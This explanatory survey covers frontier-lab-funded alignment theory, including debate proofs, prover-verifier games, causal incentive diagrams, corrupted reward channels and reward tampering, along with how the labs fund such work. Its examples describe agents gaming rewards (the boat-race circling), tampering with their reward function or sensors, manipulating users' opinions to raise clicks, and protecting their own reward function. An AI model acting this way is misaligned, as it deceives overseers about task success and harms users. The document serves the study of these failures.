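# Theory-heavy alignment research funded by frontier AI labs

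## What counts as theory-heavy work, and what counts as lab funding

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers intend. Much of it happens at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the largest models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (called DeepMind until Google merged it with Google Brain in April 2023). Their alignment teams mostly run experiments. They train a model in a new way, test it for bad behaviour, or look inside it to see how it reaches its answers, and then publish the results.

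A small part of the work instead produces a definition, a theorem, or a protocol (a set of rules for who does what, and in what order) with a proof that the protocol does its job. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives a rough idea of how small. It sorts by approach 80 papers on safe AI development that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one dealt with better ways to use human feedback in training, and 19 dealt with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a network's inner workings into concepts a person can follow. Only two fell under "safety by design", the category for formal proofs of safety and attempts to define agency rigorously. That figure probably understates the amount of theory, because each paper got a single category. For example, debate, an oversight method in which two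 AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is placed under human feedback, so a pure proof about debate would go there too.

The focus has not shifted towards theory since. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their safety team at Google DeepMind now concentrates more on getting its methods into production, and that most of its effort on debate is empirical. They still report theoretical results, including a proof that generally competent agents must learn a model of their world, and the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which addresses debaters who hide a flaw so well that nobody can find it.

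### A test for theory-heavy work

Research is theory-heavy if its main claim is a definition, a theorem or a protocol backed by a proof, and if that claim would stand without the experiments. Containing mathematics or experiments is not enough to classify a paper, because nearly every machine-learning paper has some mathematics and many theoretical papers include a small experiment.

The founding paper on debate, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), easily passes the test because its theorem doesn't depend on its experiment. Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with modest computing power can settle a very large class of questions by watching two perfect debaters. In the experiment, two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is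 an early hint that debate might work with learned agents, which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question. Passing the test shows what kind of claim a paper makes, but not that its idea works in practice.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, is a harder case. The researchers wanted language models to write solutions that others can check, a property they call legibility. In their training game, a larger model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing each solution is. The prover is rewarded for correct and convincing solutions when it plays a helpful role, and for wrong but convincing ones when it plays a sneaky role. Training alternates between the two models, so the verifier learns to catch the tricks of earlier rounds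 and the prover then adapts.

All of this has a theoretical pedigree. Kirchner and colleagues took the game from work by Anil and others in 2021, and the two conditions they want the players to meet come from the theory of interactive proofs:

- Completeness: the helpful prover always produces a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same class could produce.

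The paper proves that a verifier and prover meet both conditions exactly when they are in equilibrium, meaning that neither has an incentive to change its strategy. The theorem assumes that the prover may be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, and that the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover then replies as well as it can.

The paper still doesn't count as theory-heavy work. Kirchner and colleagues label a measurement their key result. Training for correct answers alone gives high accuracy and poor legibility, while their method keeps the solutions legible at an accuracy between that of the untrained model and that of the model trained only for correctness. They also found that, as training went on, people working under time limits got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The claim in the title depends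 on these findings. The paper's theorem relaxes the assumptions of an earlier one, and Kirchner and colleagues concede that it does not fit their set-up exactly, since language models are probabilistic and can represent only some of the functions that the theorem allows. They also have no guarantee that training would find the equilibrium efficiently. Published alone, the theorem would count as a modest piece of theory, but a paper is classified by its main claim, and this one's is about what happened when they trained the models.

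### Four ways for a company to pay

In the simplest arrangement, a company pays researchers a salary and they prove theorems on its time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lists Google DeepMind as the affiliation of all three authors, and the 2018 debate paper lists OpenAI for all three of its authors.

Often the company pays for only part of a project, through staff time on joint work with universities. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reported that its researcher Ryan Carey and DeepMind's Tom Everitt founded a working group in late 2020 to study incentives with causal models, with other members from Oxford and the University of Toronto. Each member's employer or grant-giver paid for their time. Such projects can also include a government body. The theorems in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving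 and colleagues, 2026) are joint work by researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the University of Haifa and Rutgers.

In a visiting post, an academic works at the company for a fixed period while keeping a university position. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI on these terms in 2022, on leave from the University of Texas at Austin. Such posts let a company bring in a specialist it might never have hired permanently.

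Last, a company can give a grant through a third party, which chooses the recipients. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million commitment to The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI created and whose topics include computational complexity theory. The company has the least control over this kind of funding, since OpenAI says it has no influence on the selection.

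These arrangements differ in who decides what the theorist works on, which matters more than the amount of money in judging whether a company "backed" an idea. A salaried researcher may have chosen the topic or been assigned it, and outsiders can't tell which.

### What affiliations and acknowledgements can tell

Companies do not publish what they spend on theoretical research, so the public record consists mostly of author affiliations and acknowledgments. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. This rule is workable, but it leaves out papers with a university researcher as first author and a company researcher as second, unless the company also posts them, which is a real gap for joint work on theory.

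Affiliations are good evidence of who employed whom and when. Geoffrey Irving is listed at OpenAI on the 2018 debate paper, at Google DeepMind in 2023 and at UK AISI in 2026, and research on debate theory moved with him. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), lists Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Jonah Brown-Cohen as core contributors on the company's staff. At least one of these four is an author on much of the company's theoretical work on agents and debate.

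Affiliations and acknowledgements can show that a lab funded a paper without showing how much of the work it paid for. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) has five authors. Three list only DeepMind, one lists Oxford, and Eric Langlois lists DeepMind, Toronto and the Vector Institute. The acknowledgements name grants from the Leverhulme Trust and Canada's science research council but none from DeepMind, as expected when a company pays salaries directly. A reader can be confident that DeepMind paid for some of the work but cannot tell what share, or on what terms Langlois worked there. With a third-party grant, the recipient lists a university, and only the acknowledgements might link the work to the company.

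A title page also doesn't show what a company decided internally. A manager may have asked for the research, tolerated it, or never heard of it. Projects that a company refused or stopped produce no paper, and some finished work stays private for commercial or security reasons. Delaney and colleagues call the absence of unpublished work potentially a significant limitation of their own count. Any comparison of the research companies supported therefore covers only what they also allowed to be published.

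### Reinforcement learning

Much of the theory concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. At each time step the agent is in a state, takes an action, and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each state has a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance, is called its policy, and the standard aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over time.

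*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid as its example. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The state is the position of everything on the grid, each action is a step in some direction, and a sensible policy is to walk round behind a diamond and push it towards the goal area. If no rock ever enters the goal area, a diamond that arrives at step 5 of a 20-step run and stays there earns 16 in total, and one that arrives at step 15 earns 6, so an agent that maximises total reward will hurry. The mathematics does not guarantee that the reward the agent receives matches what the designer wanted.

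### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. The arrows may not form a loop. Everitt, Carey and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the posts and the opinions both affect how much the user clicks:

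posts → opinion → clicks, and also posts → clicks

The drawing becomes a structural causal model when each variable has a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it, plus random noise for everything the drawing leaves out.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. Formally, do(opinion = *o*) replaces the function that determines the opinion with the constant *o* and leaves every other function unchanged. If we only observe that a user holds a heated political opinion, that is evidence that the system showed political posts. Those posts may attract clicks regardless of the user's opinion, so the observed link between opinion and clicks mixes the effect of the opinion with the effect of the posts. An intervention on the opinion leaves the posts unchanged, so any change in clicks must be caused by the opinion. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph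 with added nodes for an agent's decisions (here, which posts to show) and for what it is trying to maximise (clicks). Researchers can use it to work out which variables the agent has reason to influence.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the resources a computer needs to answer them grow with the length of the question. In this literature, "feasible" nearly always means that the growth is polynomial. For a question of length *n* = 100, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs ten thousand, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is far too many to run in practice.

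P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time: for example, is this number prime?

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether some of the numbers on a given list add up to exactly 1,000. Finding the right selection may be very hard, but anyone can check it by adding it up. If H is the checking procedure and *q* the question, an NP question has the form "is there a proof *x* such that H(*q*, *x*) accepts?"

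PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. There are far too many possible games to write down, but a computer can play them through one after another and reuse the same memory, because it has to store only the current line of play and a few notes. Irving and colleagues also mention counting all the primes of up to *n* bits. The computer tests the 2ⁿ candidates one by one and keeps a running total, which never takes more than about *n* bits to write.

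PSPACE matters for debate because every PSPACE question, like the Go example, can be written as a game. The question becomes whether there is a move *x*₀ such that for every reply *x*₁ there is a move *x*₂, and so on for polynomially many turns, such that H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) accepts at the end. Every question in P is also in NP, and every question in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers suspect that each class is strictly larger than the one inside it, but nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P.

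### The cases

The years are those of the main papers or, for OpenAI's payments to outsiders, of the arrangement itself.

| Idea | Company | Years | Kind of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an agent's incentives from a causal influence diagram | DeepMind, with Oxford and Toronto | 2019–2021 | Staff time on joint work |
| Reward tampering: agents that change the process producing their reward | DeepMind, with the Australian National University | 2019–2021 | Salaried staff, two of them also at the university |
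| Corrigibility: agents that accept correction and shutdown | DeepMind, later Google DeepMind, with Oxford | 2016–2023 | Staff time on joint work |
| Agency and world models: what makes a system an agent, and what a capable one must have learned | DeepMind, later Google DeepMind | 2022–2025 | Mainly salaried staff |
| Debate as a proof system | OpenAI | 2018 | Salaried staff |
| Doubly-efficient debate: an honest debater needs only feasible computation, and the judge much less | Google DeepMind | 2023 | Salaried staff |
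| Prover-estimator debate: one side puts probabilities on the other's claims | Google DeepMind, with UK AISI | 2025 | Staff time on joint work |
| Debate query complexity: how little of a debate the judge has to read | Google DeepMind, with UK AISI, Haifa and Rutgers | 2026 | Staff time on joint work |
| Complexity theory applied to AI safety (Scott Aaronson) | OpenAI | From 2022 | Visiting post |
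| Independent alignment research, complexity theory included (The Alignment Project) | OpenAI | 2026 | Grant through a third party |

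## Incentives: reading an agent's motives from a causal graph

In 2019 researchers at DeepMind asked how much of a system's behaviour they could work out from its objective and surroundings, without looking at its code. A program that learns to play the video game Pong has reason to send the ball where its opponent can't reach it, whoever wrote the program. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) proposed drawing the decision problem as a causal graph and using the graph to identify such reasons. "Incentive" is a mathematical term here. Roughly, a system has an incentive to influence something if doing so affects the score it maximises. The theory assumes nothing about feelings or wishes.

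### The diagram and the model behind it

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node:

- Chance nodes stand for things the agent doesn't choose directly, such as a user's opinion.
- Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, such as which posts to show.
- Utility nodes hold numbers, such as clicks. The agent's aim is the largest expected sum of these numbers.

An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means a direct causal effect, as in any causal graph. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link and usually drawn dotted, means that the agent knows the value at the arrow's tail when it chooses. Without a link, the agent can't observe the value directly. For example, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues draw a graph of a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on a tracker, but only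 the step count has a link to the recommendation, so the system has to use steps as a stand-in for activity.

The diagram contains no quantities, so to calculate anything we need a structural causal influence model. Everitt and colleagues define this in *Agent Incentives* as a diagram with the functions and random noise of a structural causal model. The noise at each node is independent of the noise at the others, and the decision has no function.

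The agent's policy is the missing function. Adding it gives an ordinary structural causal model, in which we can compute the expected utility or the effect of an intervention. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. Many models with different functions share the same graph, and a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one of its models has that incentive.

### Value of information and response incentives

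The paper's example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. The model's inputs are the student's high school and gender, which does not affect grades in this hypothetical cohort. The model's utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

A variable has *value of information* if the best achievable expected utility is strictly higher when the agent observes the variable than when it doesn't. The graphical test uses d-separation, a standard rule for when information can travel along a path in a causal graph. If A affects B and B affects C, or if B affects both A and C, learning A can help us predict C only while we don't know B. If A and C both affect B, learning A can help us predict C only once we know something about B. For example, a burglar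 and an earthquake can each set off an alarm. The two are unrelated until we hear the alarm, but then learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

A variable passes the test if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, some path still carries information from it to a utility node downstream of the decision. High school passes, but gender and race fail. Race affects the grade only through high school, which the system already observes.

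A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would, in some circumstances, change the decision. The graphical test is whether a directed path (one that follows the arrows) still runs from the variable to the decision after removing the information links from observations that fail the information test. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so race has a response incentive. The system's predictions depend on race even though it has no value of information.

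Everitt and colleagues tie this to a definition of fairness by Kusner and others, under which a decision is unfair if it would have changed had the person's race been different. They prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are unfair in this sense. Their remedy is to hide the high school from the system. Race then gains value of information, so the designers have to watch for new inputs that correlate with it. A response incentive is sometimes desirable, as when we want a system to respond to its shutdown button.

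### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could get higher expected utility by also choosing the function that sets that variable. The graphical test is whether a directed path leads from the variable to a utility node after the same deletion of useless links.

The definition ignores what the agent can do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) points out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring that about. The paper adds the condition that the agent must be able to influence the variable, and the resulting concept is now called the *instrumental control incentive*.

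In a later blog series, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain instrumental control incentives with a thought experiment. Suppose the agent makes its decision in two copies, one that affects the world only through the variable X and another that affects it in every other way. X has an instrumental control incentive if the first copy's choice affects utility.

Formally, let U be the total utility, and let U with subscript X_d be the total utility if X took the value it would have had under another decision *d*, while everything else followed from the actual decision. There is an incentive on X if, in some situation the agent may face, every optimal policy π* satisfies

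E[U_{X_d} | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

for some alternative *d*, with both expectations taken under π*. The graphical test is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply all four concepts to a one-step reinforcement learning problem. The agent sees a starting state and acts. The state and action determine the next state, which determines the reward.

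| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Next state | no | no | yes | yes |
| Reward | no | no | yes | yes |

The agent would benefit from a better starting state but acts too late to change it. It can change the next state but can't respond to it, because that state doesn't exist until after the agent acts.

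### What the proofs establish

Everitt and colleagues prove that each of the four tests is sound and complete. Soundness means that if a variable fails the test, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever its functions and probabilities. Completeness means that if the variable passes, at least one model with that graph has the incentive.

The proof for instrumental control has two cases. If no directed path runs from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no directed path runs from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect the utility. In both cases the two expectations above are equal, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

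The completeness proof builds a model around any path from the decision through X to a utility node. The decision is 0 or 1, each node on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1. If X took the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility would fall from 1 to 0, so the agent has an incentive to control X.

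This model is artificial, so a real system with the same graph may not have the incentive. Completeness means only that the graph alone can't rule the incentive out, so no sharper graphical test is possible. If the graph is right, the incentive is absent for any variable that fails the test, but a variable that passes needs a closer look.

Researchers had already proved the information test sound by the late 1990s, but a 1999 attempt at completeness used a faulty condition that would have missed the high school in the grades example. Two 2020 papers, both co-authored by Elias Bareinboim, reached the completeness result independently. The complete test for value of control is new in this paper, as are the definitions and tests for the two newer incentives. The paper is purely theoretical and contains no experiments. The group's Python library, PyCID, runs the tests automatically.

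### Clicks and opinions

The recommendation system from the previous section now needs two more nodes: the user's original opinions and the system's model of those opinions, which it consults when choosing posts. The graph is:

original opinions → model of opinions → posts

original opinions → influenced opinions

posts → influenced opinions → clicks, and also posts → clicks

Every chance node can have value of control, including the original opinions, which the system can't change. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility, so only they admit an instrumental control incentive. The designers want the system to pursue clicks without changing people's opinions, but it may change them to get clicks if, for example, emotional users are easier to predict.

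Here is a calculation with invented numbers. A site shows each user ten posts, either all political or all apolitical. Every user starts out calm. Half of them are excitable and become heated when they see political posts, while the other half always stay calm. Apolitical posts heat nobody, and the system can't tell the two kinds of user apart. The expected clicks per ten posts are:

| | Calm user | Heated user |
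|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 5 | 3 |
| Political posts | 4 | 8 |

Political posts earn 8 clicks from half the users and 4 from the rest, who stay calm, for an average of 6. Apolitical posts earn 5, so a system that maximises clicks shows political posts. The test for an instrumental control incentive keeps the political posts but gives users the opinions they would have had after apolitical ones. Everyone is then calm and the average drops from 6 to 4, so the system has an incentive to influence users' opinions, and that influence accounts for 2 of the 6 clicks.

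The value of control is also positive, because a system that could heat every user would get 8 clicks. The value of information about who is excitable is positive too, because a system with that knowledge would show political posts to excitable users and apolitical posts to the others, and would average 6.5 clicks.

Everitt and colleagues propose changing the objective. Instead of real clicks, the system maximises the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to utility, and so removes the incentive to influence opinions. In the example, the model predicts 4 clicks for political posts and 5 for apolitical ones, so the system shows apolitical posts. The site loses one click in six. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it continues to recommend posts that people like.

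Removing the incentive doesn't remove the effect. If calm users clicked on 5.5 political posts instead of 4, the redesigned system would choose political posts because calm users like them, and half the users would still end up heated.

### An objection to the redesign

In *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman argue that the redesign can fail even at its own task, because it depends on a prediction that the system may learn wrongly. Their example is a mobile game in which an AI picks an opponent for each new player and profits when the player buys a weapon. A longsword and an expensive mace are equally good, and players know it. Losing to a skilled opponent with a mace makes a player overrate maces and also teaches the player how to use one.

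To remove the incentive to distort the player's ranking of weapons, the designers have the AI predict purchases as if the ranking had not changed. In the training data, however, ranking and skill always change together, so there are no players who have learned to use a mace and still rank the weapons equally. A predictor can therefore fit the data perfectly by attributing mace purchases to either ranking or skill. If it attributes them to skill, the AI continues to match new players against maces.

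In a reply below the post, the researchers behind the paper agreed that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced as a side effect, which was also why they had renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive". The critics answered that the problem is worse than a side effect, since the AI can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the ranking. The researchers conceded that there may be "interesting subtleties", and *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* lists the issue as future work.

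I think the critics are right about the redesign, though their example doesn't refute the theorem. If we draw skill as a separate node, it lies on a path from the choice of opponent to the predicted purchase, and the test flags it. But the graph can look safe while a correlated variable has the same effect as the one we removed.

Another commenter on the post gave an example where the redesign helps. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a user who doesn't click leaves. Users click on each cat post with probability 50%. They click on a first panda post with probability 40%, but if they do, they come to like pandas and click on every later one. The expected number of clicks is 2 (0.4 × 5) for five panda posts and about 0.97 for five cat posts, so a click-maximiser shows pandas. The redesigned system ignores the change in taste, so it predicts only about 0.66 clicks from pandas and shows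 cats. The commenter also noted that a user's original opinions would be hard to estimate on a real site. Training on one post per user, which Carey and colleagues had suggested, would leave much less data.

### Comparing whole safety proposals

The same notation can describe an entire plan for building a safe AI system. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses it to represent the main proposals of the time, including debate. Its comparison of two proposals for learning what a person wants shows how the diagrams help.

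In reward modelling, people give feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a model trained on that feedback supplies the reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an agent act in the same environment and share a reward that only the person knows, so the agent has to infer it from what the person does. Described in words, both are ways to learn human preferences. The diagrams differ in how the reward depends on those preferences:

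- Reward modelling: preferences → feedback → reward
- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: preferences → reward

Feedback also depends on what the agent did, so in reward modelling a path runs from the agent's actions through the feedback to the reward. If we treat the agent's whole policy as one decision, the test allows for an instrumental control incentive on the feedback. Acting on that incentive would be one form of reward tampering. The cooperative scheme has no such path, because the reward depends directly on preferences that the agent can't alter. Its drawback is that the agent never sees its reward and may still be unsure at the end how well it did.

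For another comparison, suppose a question-answering system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and enough investors believe it that the company goes bankrupt. The prediction came true because people believed it, and the system earns the full reward. In the diagram, a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. In 2017, Armstrong had proposed the counterfactual oracle as a remedy, which scores the answer by what would have happened if nobody had read it. In the diagram of that design, no path runs from the real state of the world to the reward. The recommendation redesign uses the same method, which is much easier to see in the diagrams than in the descriptions.

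The diagrams also depend on how much detail the researcher includes. A diagram with a single node for the whole state of the world can hide that the reward function is part of that world. If the reward function has its own node, an incentive to change it appears.

### What the theory takes for granted

The theory assumes that someone already knows the graph. Everitt and colleagues give pairs of diagrams that predict the same outcomes under every policy but imply different incentives, so watching the agent try different policies can't always show which diagram is correct. They argue that designers often know the relevant arrows because they chose the objective. That is true of the arrow from clicks to reward, but someone still has to find out whether posts change people's opinions. The tests also give only yes-or-no answers, so the graph doesn't distinguish an incentive worth two clicks in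 six from one worth two in a million.

The results in *Agent Incentives* cover a single decision. This is enough for a one-off prediction. It is also enough for a whole reinforcement learning policy if we treat choosing the policy as one decision, but then we can't say which action the incentive belongs to. We could instead study one decision and hold the others fixed, but this is wrong if the others would adapt.

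Everitt, Fox and colleagues use actor-critic learning to show how this can mislead us. In this common training method, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them, and the actor's utility is the critic's score. No arrow runs from the state of the world to that score, so the single-agent test finds no incentive to control the state. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, and the actor ends up behaving as if it were controlling the state to get more reward. In 2022, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt extended the information test to several decisions by one agent, provided the agent remembers enough of what it knew earlier.

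The definitions also refer to optimal policies, and no trained network is optimal. But the soundness proof for instrumental control, at least, holds for any policy. If no path runs from the decision through X to the utility, no policy gains utility through X.

A more serious objection is that a trained network may have no such incentive. Training adjusts a network's parameters so that it scores well on some examples, but the resulting network may pursue a different goal or no consistent goal. The utility node would then describe the training process rather than the network.

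Everitt, Kumar and colleagues accept part of this. They call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", because a trained network often runs with fixed parameters and receives no reward. But they argue that the agent still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, and they judge this assumption by how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. They take this approach, called the intentional stance, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They admit that it leaves out the effects of limited reasoning and of inputs designed to fool an imperfect system.

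This is a reasonable answer for a strong system on tasks close to its training. It also makes the objection an empirical question. No theorem about the graph can settle whether a particular network behaves like a maximiser of its training reward, so we have to test it. The incentive analysis is only as reliable as the result of that test.

Later work narrowed some of these gaps. The Causal Incentives Working Group lists a 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, which are meant to make a system pursue a goal through some causal paths but not others, for example by engaging users without manipulating them. A later version of Carey and colleagues' paper defines an "impact incentive", which covers influence on a variable whether that influence serves the objective or is a side effect. A 2024 paper by Ward and others gives a behavioural definition of intention that researchers can apply to language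 models. Other members of the group worked on how to tell whether a system is an agent.

### Who paid

The theory is older than the group that became known for it. *Understanding Agent Incentives* and the 2019 paper on safety proposals each had four authors, all at DeepMind. Carey, at Oxford, and Langlois, at DeepMind and Toronto, joined for the 2020 paper, which *Agent Incentives* combines with *Understanding Agent Incentives*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote all four papers, so someone senior at the company was involved in the work, though this doesn't show how much the company spent on it.

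Carey and Everitt founded a working group in late 2020, and FHI soon credited it with four papers: *Agent Incentives*, one on reward tampering, one on how learning agents respond when people override their actions, and one on games. Later members who signed the group's blog series include James Fox, Lewis Hammond, Matt MacDermott, Rhys Ward and Jon Richens.

*Agent Incentives* acknowledges two outside grants, from the Leverhulme Trust (a British charity) and Canada's science research council, without naming the recipients. The Canadian grant's code is for a doctoral scholarship, so it probably supported Langlois. DeepMind mainly contributed its staff's time, especially that of Everitt, who is an author on 18 of the 20 papers from 2019 to 2024 on the group's website.

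## Reward tampering: when an agent changes its own reward

The diagrams so far show the reward as a fixed formula that turns clicks into a number. In a real system, a program computes that number from sensors, logs or people's ratings, and the agent may have access to some of these. Reward tampering means that an agent changes the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task the reward was meant to measure.

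Exploiting a badly written reward is a different problem from tampering, and researchers usually call it gaming. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game whose scoring program worked as written but rewarded the wrong thing. The agent scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, and it lost every race.

Some versions of the game *Super Mario World* have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent that found the sequence could tamper with its reward by setting its own score. A better scoring rule wouldn't help, because the agent could overwrite that too.

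### The corrupted reward channel

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) model an agent whose observed reward can differ from the true reward, which is what the designers care about. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. They judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy it could have followed had it known the environment.

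Their impossibility result is that if any corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof gives each environment a twin, in which a state with true reward *r* has true reward 1 − *r*. The twin's corruption function undoes the flip, so the agent observes the same rewards in both and behaves the same way. Suppose it runs for *t* steps and earns *G* in the original, where the best possible total is *M* and the worst is *m*. In the twin it earns *t* − *G*, and the best possible total is *t* − *m*. Its regret is therefore *M* − *G* in the original and *G* − *m* in the twin. These add up to *M* − *m*, the regret of the worst policy, so at least one is half of that or more. In the robot example, the shower and baking cakes could each be excellent or worthless, and the robot can't tell which from what it observes.

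Everitt and colleagues then assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as the lab, and that at most *q* of the others are corrupt. An ordinary agent can still fail, even if it can reach every state, stay wherever it chooses and find high rewards in many places. It goes where the observed reward is highest, which may be the shower. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do just as badly. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 per step. Both see a state's reward only while they are in that state, so neither gets evidence that the reading in the shower is wrong.

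One way around this problem is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. The agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* different states, since at most *q* states are corrupt and a majority vote must then be right. The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it asks about. Careful human evaluations in the lab can meet this condition. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case, because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

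Quantilisation, the other way to avoid the problem, needs no extra feedback. The agent visits every state and then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward. If good states far outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilising agents on a small grid with four good tiles and one corrupt tile. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. The best quantilising agent had almost the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, though its results varied widely between runs. The method is extremely inefficient as defined, and they left a practical version to future work.

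### Two ways to tamper

The 2017 model takes the corruption function as fixed. It doesn't cover an agent whose actions change how the reward works, which the paper lists as an open question. Everitt and colleagues took up that question in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, first released in 2019 and revised in 2021. They divide the process that produces the reward into a reward function, usually a program, and the information that this program receives about the world. An agent can tamper with either:

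- Reward-function tampering is inappropriate influence on the program, including on any human feedback that trains it. The designers rely on certain conditions, under which they expect the program to match the reward they intend. The agent tampers if it influences the program by making one of those conditions fail.
- Input tampering changes how the program's input relates to the facts that matter, beyond the range the designers intended. An agent that turns its head changes the camera's view, which is acceptable, but taping a picture over the lens is not. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

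Input tampering is also a kind of gaming, because the reward function itself stays as its designers wrote it.

### Rocks, diamonds and a reward the agent can change

The rocks-and-diamonds grid illustrates reward-function tampering once the agent can change the reward. Two tiles hold the values of a rock and a diamond in the goal area, each +1 or −1, and stepping on a tile flips its value. A third tile stands for the user, who resets the values to the intended ones (diamond +1, rock −1) whenever the agent walks over it. The values start reversed. The designers rely on the agent not to go around the user or step on the value tiles.

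Suppose that there are one diamond and two rocks, and that the goal area has room for all three. These are the rewards per step once the agent has finished pushing:

| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the user and delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, flips the diamond's value and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |

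Given enough time, a standard agent chooses the last row. The designers want the agent to earn reward through the path action → state → reward in the causal influence diagram. Tampering earns reward through a different path, action → later reward function → reward. Because that path exists, the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive can't rule out that the agent has reason to change its reward function.

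### Designs that remove the path

The simplest remedy is for the agent to judge all future states by its current reward function, a principle that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite their own code. This removes the arrow in the diagram from the later reward function to the reward. The agent then gains nothing by flipping the diamond's value, since it still counts future diamonds at today's value.

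One path remains. The agent's later actions will follow its later reward function, so it can steer its own future behaviour by protecting the function it has:

action → later reward function → later action → state → reward

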